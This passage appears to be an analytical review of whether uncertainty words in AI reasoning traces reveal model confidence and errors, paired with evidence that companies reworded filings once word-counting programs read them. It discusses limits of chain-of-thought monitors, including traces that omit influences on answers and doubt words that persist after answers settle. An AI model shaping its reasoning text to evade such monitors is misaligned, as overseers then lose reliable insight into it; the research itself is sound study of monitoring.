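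Other researchers have found the length of the reasoning more useful. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, report that length predicts errors about as well as stated confidence does, even after adjusting for problem difficulty. In *SELFDOUBT*, length was barely better than chance for one model on one benchmark, but it beat the hedging ratio for four of the seven models on a set of graduate-level science questions.

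Measuring a trace's length requires no word list and no decision about what *likely* means, so a word-list monitor should have to predict errors even among traces of similar length.

### Asking the same question again

Difficulty could mislead researchers even if topic and length did not. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues concede that uncertainty words might simply be more common around hard problems. To see why this matters, suppose that a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

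| | Share of traces expressing doubt | Accuracy with doubt | Accuracy without doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Hard questions | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| All questions | 50% | 50% | 80% |

In the combined data, traces with doubt are 30 points less accurate, but only because most of them are about hard questions. Doubt makes no difference to accuracy within the easy questions or within the hard ones.

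To hold difficulty constant, researchers can have a model answer the same question many times and compare the attempts that express doubt with those that don't. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, made this comparison as part of a study of 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and some worked with images as well as text.

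A language model, GPT-4o, read each trace and recorded whether it expressed doubt, ambiguity or confusion, so the labels don't come from word counts. Three other models judged a sample of the text traces. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, they agreed with GPT-4o on this label at 71% to 79%, higher than the 60% for the students who read newspaper articles for the Economic Policy Uncertainty index.

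Models trained to reason at length expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for models without this training. On each benchmark, the reasoning models expressed doubt three to seven times as often. Their traces were also longer, but the difference remained when comparing text traces of similar length, except among the shortest.

In the combined data, answers were less accurate when the trace contained expressions of doubt. For text questions, accuracy was 51% with such expressions and 65% without them, a gap of 14 points. For questions with images, the gap was 16 points.

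These figures mix different models, which can hide a relationship as well as create one. On image questions, the gap was 30 points within the reasoning models and 25 points within the others, but 16 points when they were combined. Reasoning models expressed more doubt and were more accurate, which partly offset the lower accuracy of doubtful traces in the combined figure. A monitor that applied one threshold to several models would have the same problem.

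Nyandwi and colleagues then ran two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems, eight times each. For the version trained to reason at length, attempts that expressed doubt were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than other attempts at the same problem (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +3.4). A related reasoning model was 1.7 points less accurate on image problems when it expressed doubt, also consistent with no difference. Only the text model without reasoning training showed a clear gap of 9 points.

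For the reasoning models, most of the gap in the combined data could come from question difficulty. In that case, the words would still help a monitor find errors among thousands of different questions, because they would indicate which questions are hard. But the monitor couldn't use them to decide which of two attempts at the same question to trust, and someone who already knew how often the model failed on such questions might learn nothing from them.

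This test could have missed a modest effect, because any problem the reasoning model solved on all eight attempts contributes a difference of zero and pulls the average towards zero. There were probably many such problems, since the model was right about 88% of the time in what appears to be the same set of attempts. However, other labels did show large differences in the same test. Attempts in which the model corrected itself were 27 points more accurate than other attempts at the same problem.

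Nyandwi and colleagues use the label "confidence calibration" when the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. It was one of the labels most closely associated with right answers. Text answers with the label were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20% without it. This gap is less impressive than it looks because the judge was given the correct answer, and a judge with that answer will naturally rate a model that got it wrong as overconfident. The doubt label is less vulnerable to this problem, since doubt is visible in the text, but using a judge without the answer would have been a cleaner test.

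In another experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on one set of mathematics problems and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another. They warn that the prompt changed several things at once, so the result doesn't prove that doubt itself causes errors.

### Where other studies agree and conflict

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, also compared attempts at the same question but got a different result. They generated 100 attempts per question with versions of two open-weight models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Wrong attempts had a higher density of hedges such as *perhaps* and *might*, and of words such as *wait* and *alternatively*. Wrong attempts were also longer, but that can't by itself explain the difference, because the counts were divided by length.

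The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Nyandwi and colleagues recorded whether a trace expressed any doubt, so one *maybe* counted as much as thirty. Wang and colleagues measured how often the words appeared, and their questions included harder competition problems. If a single hedge is normal but constant hedging predicts wrong answers, both results could be right. No one seems to have tested this by applying both measures to the same traces.

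Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on their word counts. Its F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases, was 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were correct. If 76% were correct, labeling every answer as correct would also give a score of 0.86.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) controlled statistically for the question, the model and the trace length. On visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more markers such as *wait*, *actually* and *hmm* per 1,000 characters than correct ones, or about nine more in a trace of 20,000 characters. On relational reasoning problems, wrong traces instead had more repetition, although each model made only five to eight errors there. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the study compares different models on the same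 puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, looked at the first word of each paragraph in reasoning traces. In one 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the average probability of *Wait* in that position was 26% in wrong traces and 15% in right ones. *Therefore* was more likely in right traces. The most informative words were nearly the same in the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of this model but differed between models of the same size with different training. *The* was associated with right answers in one model and wrong answers in another. A word list tested on one model may therefore need retesting whenever the training changes.

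The results for *wait* may be compatible with the finding by Nyandwi and colleagues that self-correction went with right answers. Their judge looked for traces in which the model revised an earlier claim, whereas a word counter includes every *wait*, even when no revision follows.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* linked tentative words to wrong answers in four models released in 2025, including GPT-5. The models were labelling what teachers said in class, and the words came from short explanations that the researchers had asked for, not from reasoning traces. The paper's main example of hedging shows how easily a count of these words can mislead. In it, an explanation reports a student's idea about a floating object, that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The word *might* is part of the student's idea, so it need not express any doubt about the label.

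Final answers seem to contain less information than traces. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but so few answers contained hedges that the AUROC was only 0.56. Nyandwi and colleagues checked the visible responses of seven frontier models to difficult science questions. Responses that expressed doubt were right 51.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the rest. They didn't repeat the questions for these models, so the 23-point gap may again reflect differences in question difficulty.

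## Do those words show how unsure the model is?

Uncertainty words can predict wrong answers merely because they are more common when questions are hard. In that case they wouldn't show which of two equally hard questions the model is less sure about.

A model that has absorbed a common misconception may be confident in it and write "certainly". Its wording then matches its confidence, even though the answer is wrong and the model is badly calibrated. Researchers can check whether the two match only if they measure confidence independently of the wording.

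### Measuring a model's own confidence

A model's *intrinsic confidence* is how strongly it favors an answer, regardless of how confident its words sound. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they estimate it in several ways.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and check whether its answers agree. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, generated 20 more answers to each question and used a language model to compare each one with the original sentence. An answer scored 0 if it agreed with the sentence, 1 if it contradicted it, and 0.5 if the case was unclear. Confidence is one minus the average score. If 14 answers agree, 4 contradict and 2 are unclear, confidence is 1 − (4 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.75.

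Repeated sampling is harder to apply to reasoning traces, because a second trace may take different steps to the same answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) therefore kept each trace up to a given step, generated ten continuations from that point, and counted the share that were consistent with the original step.

Another approach uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Their spread is the *entropy*:

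**H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)**

where p(v) is the probability of token *v* and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33 with natural logarithms. If it gives them 50% each, the entropy is 0.69.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* summarises how entropy and two related measures change along a trace. The summary uses their averages near the start, middle and end, how steeply they fall, and how straight the decline is. In five small models, it predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on school arithmetic problems, and still reached 0.80 using only the first 300 tokens. On logic puzzles the range was 0.52 to 0.80, so for some models it was barely better than chance. Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less.

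In one example, a model had to say how much more likely one result of a die roll was than another. It considered the difference and the ratio, then wrongly chose the ratio, and its measured uncertainty jumped at that point. However, the largest jumps came at the opening of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading, probably because of formatting. Measures based on probabilities, like word counts, can therefore pick up irrelevant features of the text.

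Researchers can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers which answer the model will eventually give. They then use the probability the probe assigns to that answer as the model's confidence. More simply, they can interrupt the trace and make the model answer immediately.

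None of these is a gold standard. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that work with images and text, argues that a trace makes its final answer more predictable as it nears the end, so the answer's probability rises whether or not it is right. *U-Space* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the question and answer fixed and inserted irrelevant counting sequences of increasing length between them. The uncertainty scores still changed, and different scores moved in opposite directions.

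Gani and colleagues found that the measures disagree even on identical traces. They compared two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on five benchmarks. On average, QwQ was more confident according to resampling and a measure that combines activations with token probabilities, but DeepSeek-R1 was more confident according to token probabilities alone. Whether a model's words seem to match its confidence therefore depends on which measure the researcher chose.

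### Two explanations for a hedge

One explanation is that hedges carry usable information about confidence. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) supports this by arguing that a model chooses each token based on the text so far, so writing "Wait, is that correct?" makes an internal assessment available to later steps. The paper goes too far in calling unwritten assessments inert, because later computation can also use the activations from earlier tokens. Still, writing down a doubt plausibly makes the model more likely to check its work.

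The other explanation is that hedges are partly a learned style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small language models that had not been trained on human preferences. A classical Chinese model used polite formulas such as "This foolish minister does not know" on familiar topics, but had no such formulas for unfamiliar ones. GPT-2, an early English model, hedged about equally on both, and Japanese models trained on Wikipedia hardly hedged. The English test used only 30 questions, and none of the models were reasoning models, but the results show that a model can learn hedging phrases that aren't linked to what it knows.

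Larger models may keep some of these habits. Ulmer and colleagues found that the uncertainty expressions most common in public collections of text also tended to be the most common in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. They could not confirm that the models had trained on those collections. They also cite evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, give lower scores to statements containing weakening words. This could make a model sound more confident without changing how confident it is. The effect is probably weaker on traces, since training usually rewards only the final answer.

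If hedges reflect how unsure a model is, it should hedge more when its confidence is low, use different words for different levels of confidence, and hedge less once it has settled on an answer. If hedges are mostly style, their use should depend on the subject, the audience and the model, much as executives' habits shaped their answers on earnings calls, and the model should keep hedging after it has settled on an answer.

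### Does "probably" mean the same thing each time?

A model might use *perhaps* differently from people but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in May 2026 with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each uncertainty phrase, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained it and called the result the *marker internal confidence*. If a model's answers agree 90% of the time when it writes *probably*, that word means about 0.9 for that model on that task.

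The table shows some of these averages for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

| Phrase | Trivia about people and works | Spotting false statements | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| *probably* | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| *likely* | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| *might* | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| *possibly* | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Within each task, *probably* went with more confidence than *possibly*, as expected. But confidence depended more on the task than on the word. *Possibly* in a science answer went with more confidence than *probably* in a trivia answer, so a monitor that gave each word a fixed weight would get the model's confidence wrong on one task or the other.

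To measure this problem, Liu and Cohan used each phrase's average confidence on one set of questions to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, for new questions from the same set, and between 0.12 and 0.29 for other sets. It rose for every model, including from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. For several models, a phrase's average confidence was also higher on question sets where the model was more accurate, so what a phrase meant depended partly on how easy the task was.

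The order of the phrases seemed more stable. For most models, the ranking on one task correlated at about 0.7 or more with the ranking on another. But the phrases included "no hedge", and when Liu and Cohan removed it, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. For example, it fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Most models therefore distinguished hedging from not hedging much more consistently than one hedge from another. Similarly, *SELFDOUBT* found that traces without any hedges were unusually reliable. This suggests that a monitor would gain little from separate lists of weak and strong hedges.

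Individual sentences can be far from the average. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that an athlete was born in Belgrade, but its measured confidence in the sentence was 1.00. The mismatch may be due to the measure as much as the model, because a model that expresses the same doubt every time is perfectly consistent and so scores as fully confident.

The study is only indirect evidence about reasoning traces. It looked at short answers from models whose reasoning was switched off or set to the minimum, and the models were told to hedge precisely, with at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. Models write very differently in their traces, where nobody has asked them to report confidence and a sentence may be a passing thought.

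Gani and colleagues did study traces. A language model scored how decisive each step sounded from 0 to 1, and they compared this with the step's intrinsic confidence:

**faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|**

For the same two models, average faithfulness was between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the measure of confidence. A model can score this high even if its wording doesn't follow its confidence at all. For example, if confidence ranged evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 and every step's wording scored 0.7 for decisiveness, the average gap would be 0.1 and faithfulness would be 0.9.

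A better test is whether wording and confidence rise and fall together, which can be checked roughly using the paper's averages for the five benchmarks. For QwQ-32B, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence is 0.9 when confidence is measured from activations, 0.8 from token probabilities, and −0.3 from resampling. These figures are imprecise with only five benchmarks, but the first two fit the information explanation and the third doesn't.

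### Doubt before and after the answer settles

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that written doubts carry information. They trained probes on the activations of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also used a separate language model to mark the steps in each trace where the reasoning model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered.

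For DeepSeek-R1 on a broad multiple-choice exam, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end in 215 of 522 traces. Such moments made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. Most were reconsiderations, which were also about twice as common in the less confident traces.

A twofold difference is useful but leaves many false alarms. If moments of reconsideration occurred independently in traces of 20 steps, about 33% of the confident traces would contain at least one, compared with 60% of the others. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. The comparison also doesn't control for the question. Confident traces are presumably more often about easy questions, so the difference could again reflect difficulty.

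Boppana and colleagues then checked whether written reconsiderations tended to appear near changes in the probe's reading. For DeepSeek-R1 on the exam, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large change as elsewhere. This pattern did not appear on graduate-level science questions, and for GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the change. The results also depended heavily on how many steps ahead the researchers looked.

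Their examples show both kinds of trace. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% confident from the first step, according to the probe, but it went through all four options three times in its trace. On a question about Python, it first favoured an answer that was right for an older version of the language. At step 38 it noted the difference between versions, and the probe's reading changed at about the same time. Both traces read like deliberation, but only the second shows a change of mind.

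Scalena and colleagues looked for the point after which the answer no longer changes. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, each time making the model give its final answer and recording the probability it assigned to that answer. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that produces the largest increase in this probability. If the probabilities after four successive sentences are 12%, 15%, 80% and 84%, the boundary is the third sentence.

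The change was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the benchmark, but only 13% to 23% of the way through those of a Gemma 4 model. Most of the words a monitor would count in a Gemma trace therefore appeared after the answer had settled.

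The researchers then counted how often *wait*, *but*, *check*, *let's* and similar markers appeared in the first three words of a sentence, to exclude ordinary uses later in the sentence. In all three models, the markers were about as common after the boundary as before it. *Wait* and *but* were among the most frequent on both sides. *Let's* was somewhat more common before the boundary in only two of the models. *Wait* alone therefore can't show whether the answer is still undecided.

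This is good evidence for the style explanation, but it doesn't prove that the later doubts are only style. The model may be checking its answer and finding it right, as a person might when rechecking a sum. The method also measures the answer a model would give if interrupted, which may not capture everything the remaining text does.

Another test by Scalena and colleagues suggests that the later text has some influence. They altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces and asked for the answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The earlier text clearly matters more, but altering half the numbers in the later text still changed over a quarter of the answers. The comparison is uneven because traces altered after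 the boundary still contained the intact reasoning from before it.

The results favour a mixture of the two explanations. Low confidence makes doubt words more common, but their normal frequency depends on the model and the task, so a count should be compared with a baseline for the same model and task.

### Doubts that never appear in the trace

Doubts that a model doesn't write down are a harder problem than hedging words that express no doubt. If a list counts too many harmless uses of *wait*, researchers can remove the word or count it only in certain positions, but no change to the list will detect a doubt that isn't in the text. Suppose a model writes down half of its doubts and a list catches 90% of those. The list finds 45% of all the doubts, and even a perfect list would find only 50%.

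A low score is therefore ambiguous, because the model may be confident or may be unsure without expressing it. In Liu and Cohan's study, one of GPT-5's short answers included the claim that colder oceans are "often more hostile" to algae, but the model's measured confidence in that sentence was only 0.25. The word *often* limits how widely the claim applies without expressing doubt about whether it is true. Even a vocabulary built for a particular model, as in *SELFDOUBT*, can't detect doubt that the model never wrote, though it can catch unusual phrasing.

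The same limit applies to influences on an answer, which a model's reasoning can also omit. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026) measured such omissions on a difficult medical-diagnosis task. It compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers it gave with the fact.

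Bürger and colleagues found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence. These figures cover only cases in which the model had almost no chance of answering correctly without writing a trace, so even a trace the model needs can leave out something that affected the answer. Sex can be a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis, but a reader of the trace wouldn't know that it had affected the answer. The researchers could detect either influence only by changing the question and generating many new answers, and even then they couldn't tell which individual answers it had affected.

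## What did companies do once the word lists were public?

In 2011, Loughran and McDonald warned that managers who knew which words lowered share returns would "systematically avoid those words". This was one reason Loughran and McDonald made their lists so long.

A few common words account for much of the count, so a long list gives less protection than its length suggests. The 30 most common negative words in 10-Ks include *restated*, *restructuring*, *litigation*, *discontinued* and *termination*. A typical company that halved its use of these five would lower its negative score by about 4% without changing its use of the other 2,332 words. Some listed words are hard to avoid, since a company that lost money has to report a *loss*, but others have easy substitutes. A manager can write that a contract *ended* instead of mentioning its *termination*.

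Managers were already choosing words with human readers in mind, which researchers call *tone management*. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Huang, Teoh and Zhang, who found that an abnormally positive tone in earnings press releases was followed by poor earnings and cash flows for up to three years. Managers also use tone to lower expectations. Allee and DeAngelis found that companies adjust it on earnings calls to temper extreme forecasts of their performance. Once the finance word lists were public, managers could also look up the exact words that a program would count.

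At least one executive, Luke Ellis, has described being coached to avoid words and phrases that trading programs might pick up. He took the coaching while chief executive of Man Group, an investment firm that uses such programs to manage part of its money.

### Which companies have machine readers?

In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested whether companies in general did the same after 2011. The detailed results are in their 2022 drafts. They reasoned that a company has more to gain from avoiding listed words if many of its readers are computers, so they needed to know how often computers read each company's filings.

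The SEC's website logged every request for a filing and the internet address it came from. Cao and colleagues called a request a *machine download* if it came from an address that downloaded filings from more than 50 companies that day, or if the log attributed it to a web crawler. They counted only downloads in the first seven days after each filing appeared. By this measure, machine downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs (the shorter quarterly reports) rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

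Cao and colleagues traced the most active IP addresses to large investors and found that five of the top ten were hedge funds known for algorithmic trading, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. They also found that shares traded sooner after a filing appeared if the company usually had more machine downloads. Both findings suggest that traders were using some of the downloading computers, although a bulk download doesn't prove that anyone scored the text.

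However, the 20 most active investors made only about 2.5 million machine downloads between 2004 and 2016, about 1.5% of the total for 2016 alone. Some investors may have used addresses that nobody could trace to them, but most of the downloads remain unexplained. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* reports a similar caveat from Loughran that not all bulk downloaders wanted trading information.

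Companies with more machine downloads also produced filings that were easier for a program to process. Applebee's 2005 report was hard to process because it had a table without the code that marks it as a table and referred to more than ten separate exhibits, while the Bank of Hawaii's 2012 report labelled every row and cell. Downloads by ordinary readers were not related to formatting in this way. Better formatting is harmless, even helpful, because it makes the same information easier to find, but changing the words to improve a score can make the score less accurate.

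### Comparing companies before and after 2011

Cao and colleagues collected 324,607 filings from 2004 to 2016, three-quarters of them quarterly reports. Their main comparison uses about 158,500 of these because it excludes filings from 2011 and those with incomplete data.

The researchers checked whether word counts changed more after 2011 at companies with more machine readers. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because the financial crisis falls in the earlier period. Suppose that negative words fall from 1.70% to 1.65% of the text at companies with few machine readers, and from 1.70% to 1.56% at companies with many. The fall of 0.05 percentage points presumably would have happened anyway, so the extra 0.09 points at companies with many machine readers is the estimated response to the list. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

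The actual regression treats machine readership as a matter of degree:

**Nᵢⱼₜ = β₁(Dᵢⱼₜ × Postₜ) + β₂Dᵢⱼₜ + δOᵢⱼₜ + γXᵢₜ + αᵢ + λₜ + eᵢⱼₜ**

for filing *j* by company *i* in year *t*. The terms are:

- N is the percentage of words in the filing that are on the finance negative list.
- D is the natural logarithm of the average number of machine downloads that the company's filings received over the previous four quarters.
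- Post is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for filings up to 2010.
- O is the same as D but for all other downloads, so that a company's general popularity doesn't count as machine readership.
- X stands for 11 characteristics of the company, including its size, profits, debt and recent share returns.
- αᵢ is a constant for each company, which allows for companies that always write gloomily.
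- λₜ is a constant for each year, which removes any change that affected all companies equally.
- e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The coefficient β₂ measures how machine readership and negative words were related before 2011, and β₁ measures how much that relationship changed afterwards. If companies avoided the listed words because computers were counting them, β₁ should be negative.

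Cao and colleagues ran the same regression on the Harvard negative list as a control. They describe the Harvard words as the ones human readers perceive as negative, which is a little odd because psychologists built the list for a computer program. The list still makes sense as a control because it was decades old and nothing happened to it in 2011, so a general move towards cheerful writing should have lowered scores on both lists.

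The table gives the results for these two lists and the other finance lists. The last two columns give the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads, calculated as β₁ times 1.763, the standard deviation of D.

| Word list | Average share of words | β₁ | Change in share | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance negative | 1.63% | −0.050 | −0.088 points | −5% |
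| Harvard negative | 4.04% | +0.029 | +0.051 points | +1% |
| Uncertainty | 1.43% | −0.021 | −0.037 points | −3% |
| Weak modal | 0.52% | −0.034 | −0.060 points | −12% |
| Strong modal | 0.30% | −0.007 | −0.012 points | −4% |
| Litigious | 0.97% | −0.057 | −0.100 points | −10% |

All six coefficients are statistically significant. Scores fell on every finance list, while the Harvard score rose slightly. In a 50,000-word 10-K, the first row equals about 44 fewer negative words out of roughly 810.

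Managers may have replaced words on the finance list with synonyms from the Harvard list, as Cao and colleagues suggest, but the rise in the Harvard score is weak evidence for this. Most of the Harvard words in company filings are terms such as *tax* and *costs*, which nobody would substitute for *misstatement*. The rise also disappears when the regression has a constant for each industry instead of each company.

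### What happened to the hedges?

The results for uncertain language matter most for anyone who wants to count hedges in a model's reasoning. Weak modal words, such as *could* and *might*, fell by 0.060 points, but the whole uncertainty list fell by only 0.037. If all the weak modal words are also on the uncertainty list, the other words on that list must have risen by 0.023 points. That would mean companies with more machine readers used fewer everyday hedges but slightly more words like *contingency* and *fluctuate*.

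The gap also existed before the list was published. Up to 2010, the coefficient on machine downloads (β₂) for weak modal words was already −0.021 and highly significant (t = −10). After 2011, the total coefficient was −0.055. Publication may have strengthened the pattern, but something else must have started it.

These companies also used words of certainty less often. A company that had become more confident should have used *might* less and *will* more, so a fall in both fits deliberate avoidance better than growing confidence. Loughran and McDonald had found that both kinds of word went with lower returns, which gave managers a reason to avoid them. But warnings and forecasts often use both kinds, so both would also fall if warnings and forecasts came to make up a smaller share of these companies' filings. The regression doesn't adjust for that share.

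### A modest effect

D is a logarithm, so an increase of one standard deviation corresponds to nearly six times as many downloads (e^1.763 ≈ 5.8). Much of the spread in D exists only because downloads grew quickly everywhere between 2004 and 2016.

A fairer yardstick is the difference between similar companies in the same year. In Cao and colleagues' data, the year and the company characteristics together explain 92.4% of the variation in D. The standard deviation of what remains is about

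1.763 × √(1 − 0.924) ≈ 0.49.

On this scale, a company with one standard deviation more machine downloads reduced its negative words by 0.050 × 0.49 ≈ 0.024 percentage points. That is about 1.5% of the average, or 12 words in a 50,000-word report. For the uncertainty list, the reduction is only about five words.

An effect this small would hardly change how companies rank by tone. But it is an average, probably of many companies that changed nothing and a few that carefully rewrote their reports. The companies that try hardest to avoid the listed words could be the ones an investor most wants to identify.

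### Fewer restatements, or fewer mentions of them?

Cao and colleagues also looked for the words that companies avoided most, among those on the finance negative list but not the Harvard list. They compared each word's average frequency per filing in 2004–2010 with that in 2012–2016. The ten words that fell most were *restructuring*, *termination*, *restatement*, *declined*, *correction*, *misstatement*, *terminated*, *late*, *alleged* and *omitted*. Each appeared 0.15 to 0.35 fewer times per filing, or about one fewer time in every three to seven filings. The largest percentage falls were between 10% and 35%, and *restatement* had the largest.

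A nervous manager might remove these words, but they also describe things that happen to companies. A *restatement* is a correction to published accounts, and a company with nothing to correct has no reason to use the word. If companies restated their accounts less often after 2011, or closed fewer factories once the recession had ended, the words would have become rarer without anyone avoiding them. *Declined* and *late* might have been common because reports described how sales had declined since late 2008.

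This ranking of words appears to be a before-and-after comparison, without the contrast between companies that makes the main result credible. It can't distinguish whether companies were avoiding the words or using them less because conditions had improved.

The main regression addresses part of this objection by including year constants, which remove the average effect of the recovery, and company constants, which remove permanent differences between companies. A figure in the paper shows that the companies with the most and fewest machine downloads followed similar paths until 2011 and separated afterwards, so the result doesn't look like the continuation of an older trend.

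Cao and colleagues then added three kinds of bad event to the regression: accounting misstatements that led to SEC enforcement, bankruptcies, and forced departures of chief executives. The estimate hardly changed. But the test leaves out ordinary restatements and restructurings, the two events that best match the list of avoided words. Ordinary restatements are missing because SEC enforcement covers only serious cases. Restructurings are missing too, although the researchers mention them in a footnote as one of the events they considered.

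The Harvard list doesn't solve this problem either. *Restructuring*, *restatement* and *termination* are on the finance list but not on the Harvard list, so a fall in the number of real restructurings would lower the finance score without changing the Harvard score. The effect would be the same if companies deliberately avoided these words.

The events could explain the main result only if they affected companies with more machine readers more strongly. This is possible because machine downloads were higher for large and heavily traded companies, which may have recovered from the crisis differently from small ones. The regression adjusts for size, but it assumes that the relationship between size and wording was the same before and after 2011. Letting that relationship change in 2011 would be an easy additional test.

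### Was 2011 the right year?

Loughran and McDonald had posted their paper online in 2009, so some investors and companies could have known about the lists two years before the assumed start date. Few people seem to have noticed, since other researchers cited the paper only 10 times before 2011 and 243 times by 2013. Any company that responded early would make the "before" period look more like the "after" period, so early responses should shrink the estimated effect rather than create it.

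Cao and colleagues point out that a finance paper takes about three years on average to reach print, with a standard deviation of 1.8 years. The publication date is therefore close to random, so companies' wording is unlikely to have been about to change at that moment for some other reason. This argument is weaker if the lists were available from 2009, because the publication date then matters less. There is also another possible cause. Between 2009 and 2011 the SEC phased in a rule that required companies to submit their accounts in a machine-readable format. The rule covered the financial statements and not the prose, but it would have reminded every company that computers were reading its filings.

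### Who had reason to avoid the words?

If companies were managing their scores, those with the most to gain should have responded most. Companies selling shares or bonds want to make a good impression, so Cao and colleagues compared companies that were about to raise a lot of money with the rest. For the gap between the finance and Harvard scores, the estimate of β₁ was −0.102 for the companies raising money and −0.075 for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but only weakly significant (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test).

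Investors can sue a company that leaves out bad news. The estimate was closer to zero in the industries with the highest risk of litigation (−0.054) than elsewhere (−0.090), with p = 0.03, again one-sided. Fear of lawsuits therefore seems to limit how far companies go, much as it discourages them from deleting old warnings.

Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that machine readers could have the opposite effect on the accounts themselves. Numbers are easier to verify than tone, so a manager who expects a computer to check them may have less freedom to slant them.

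The negative list became less useful for predicting returns after 2011, according to Cao and colleagues. Companies learning to avoid the words could explain this, but so could investors learning to trade on them, because prices would then already reflect the information. Signals that predict returns often weaken once researchers publish them. In a study by Frankel and co-authors, the dictionary method failed to capture the tone of 10-Ks filed between 1996 and 2019. Zheng and colleagues, who cite the study, suspect that changes in companies' language were the reason.

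No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison of companies with more and fewer machine readers. The closest support comes from work on word meanings by Zheng and colleagues, who found that the way annual reports used the listed negative words changed significantly after the 2011 release. This is separate evidence because it measures how companies used the words rather than how often, and it doesn't involve machine downloads. They also found a significant change after the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls took effect, so companies' use of negative words responds to legal requirements and perhaps also to published lists.

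### A response to language models?

In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that uses word order and context. Replacing one word with a milder synonym might not hide bad news from such a model, so a company would have to rewrite whole sentences or leave the news out. Cao and colleagues report in their published article that companies with more machine readers responded to BERT too.

In the test described in their June 2022 draft, they used FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, to label each sentence in management's discussion and analysis, then calculated the share labeled negative. The SEC had stopped releasing its download logs in 2017, so they used two other measures of machine readership. One was the share of a company's stock held by investors that had recently advertised AI jobs. The other was the supply of information-technology graduates in the states where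 those investors had their headquarters. Investors mostly chose those locations long before they used AI, so the supply of graduates is unlikely to have affected a company's reports except through machine readership.

By both measures, companies with more AI-equipped investors reduced their negative sentences more after BERT's release (t = −2.1 and −3.6). This evidence is weaker than the evidence for 2011, because the data leave out 2018 and end in 2019, so they cover only one year after the release. The researchers scored the reports with FinBERT, which dates from 2020, so no company could have tested its 2019 report on that model. A company might have built something similar, written more positively in general, or had less bad news that year.

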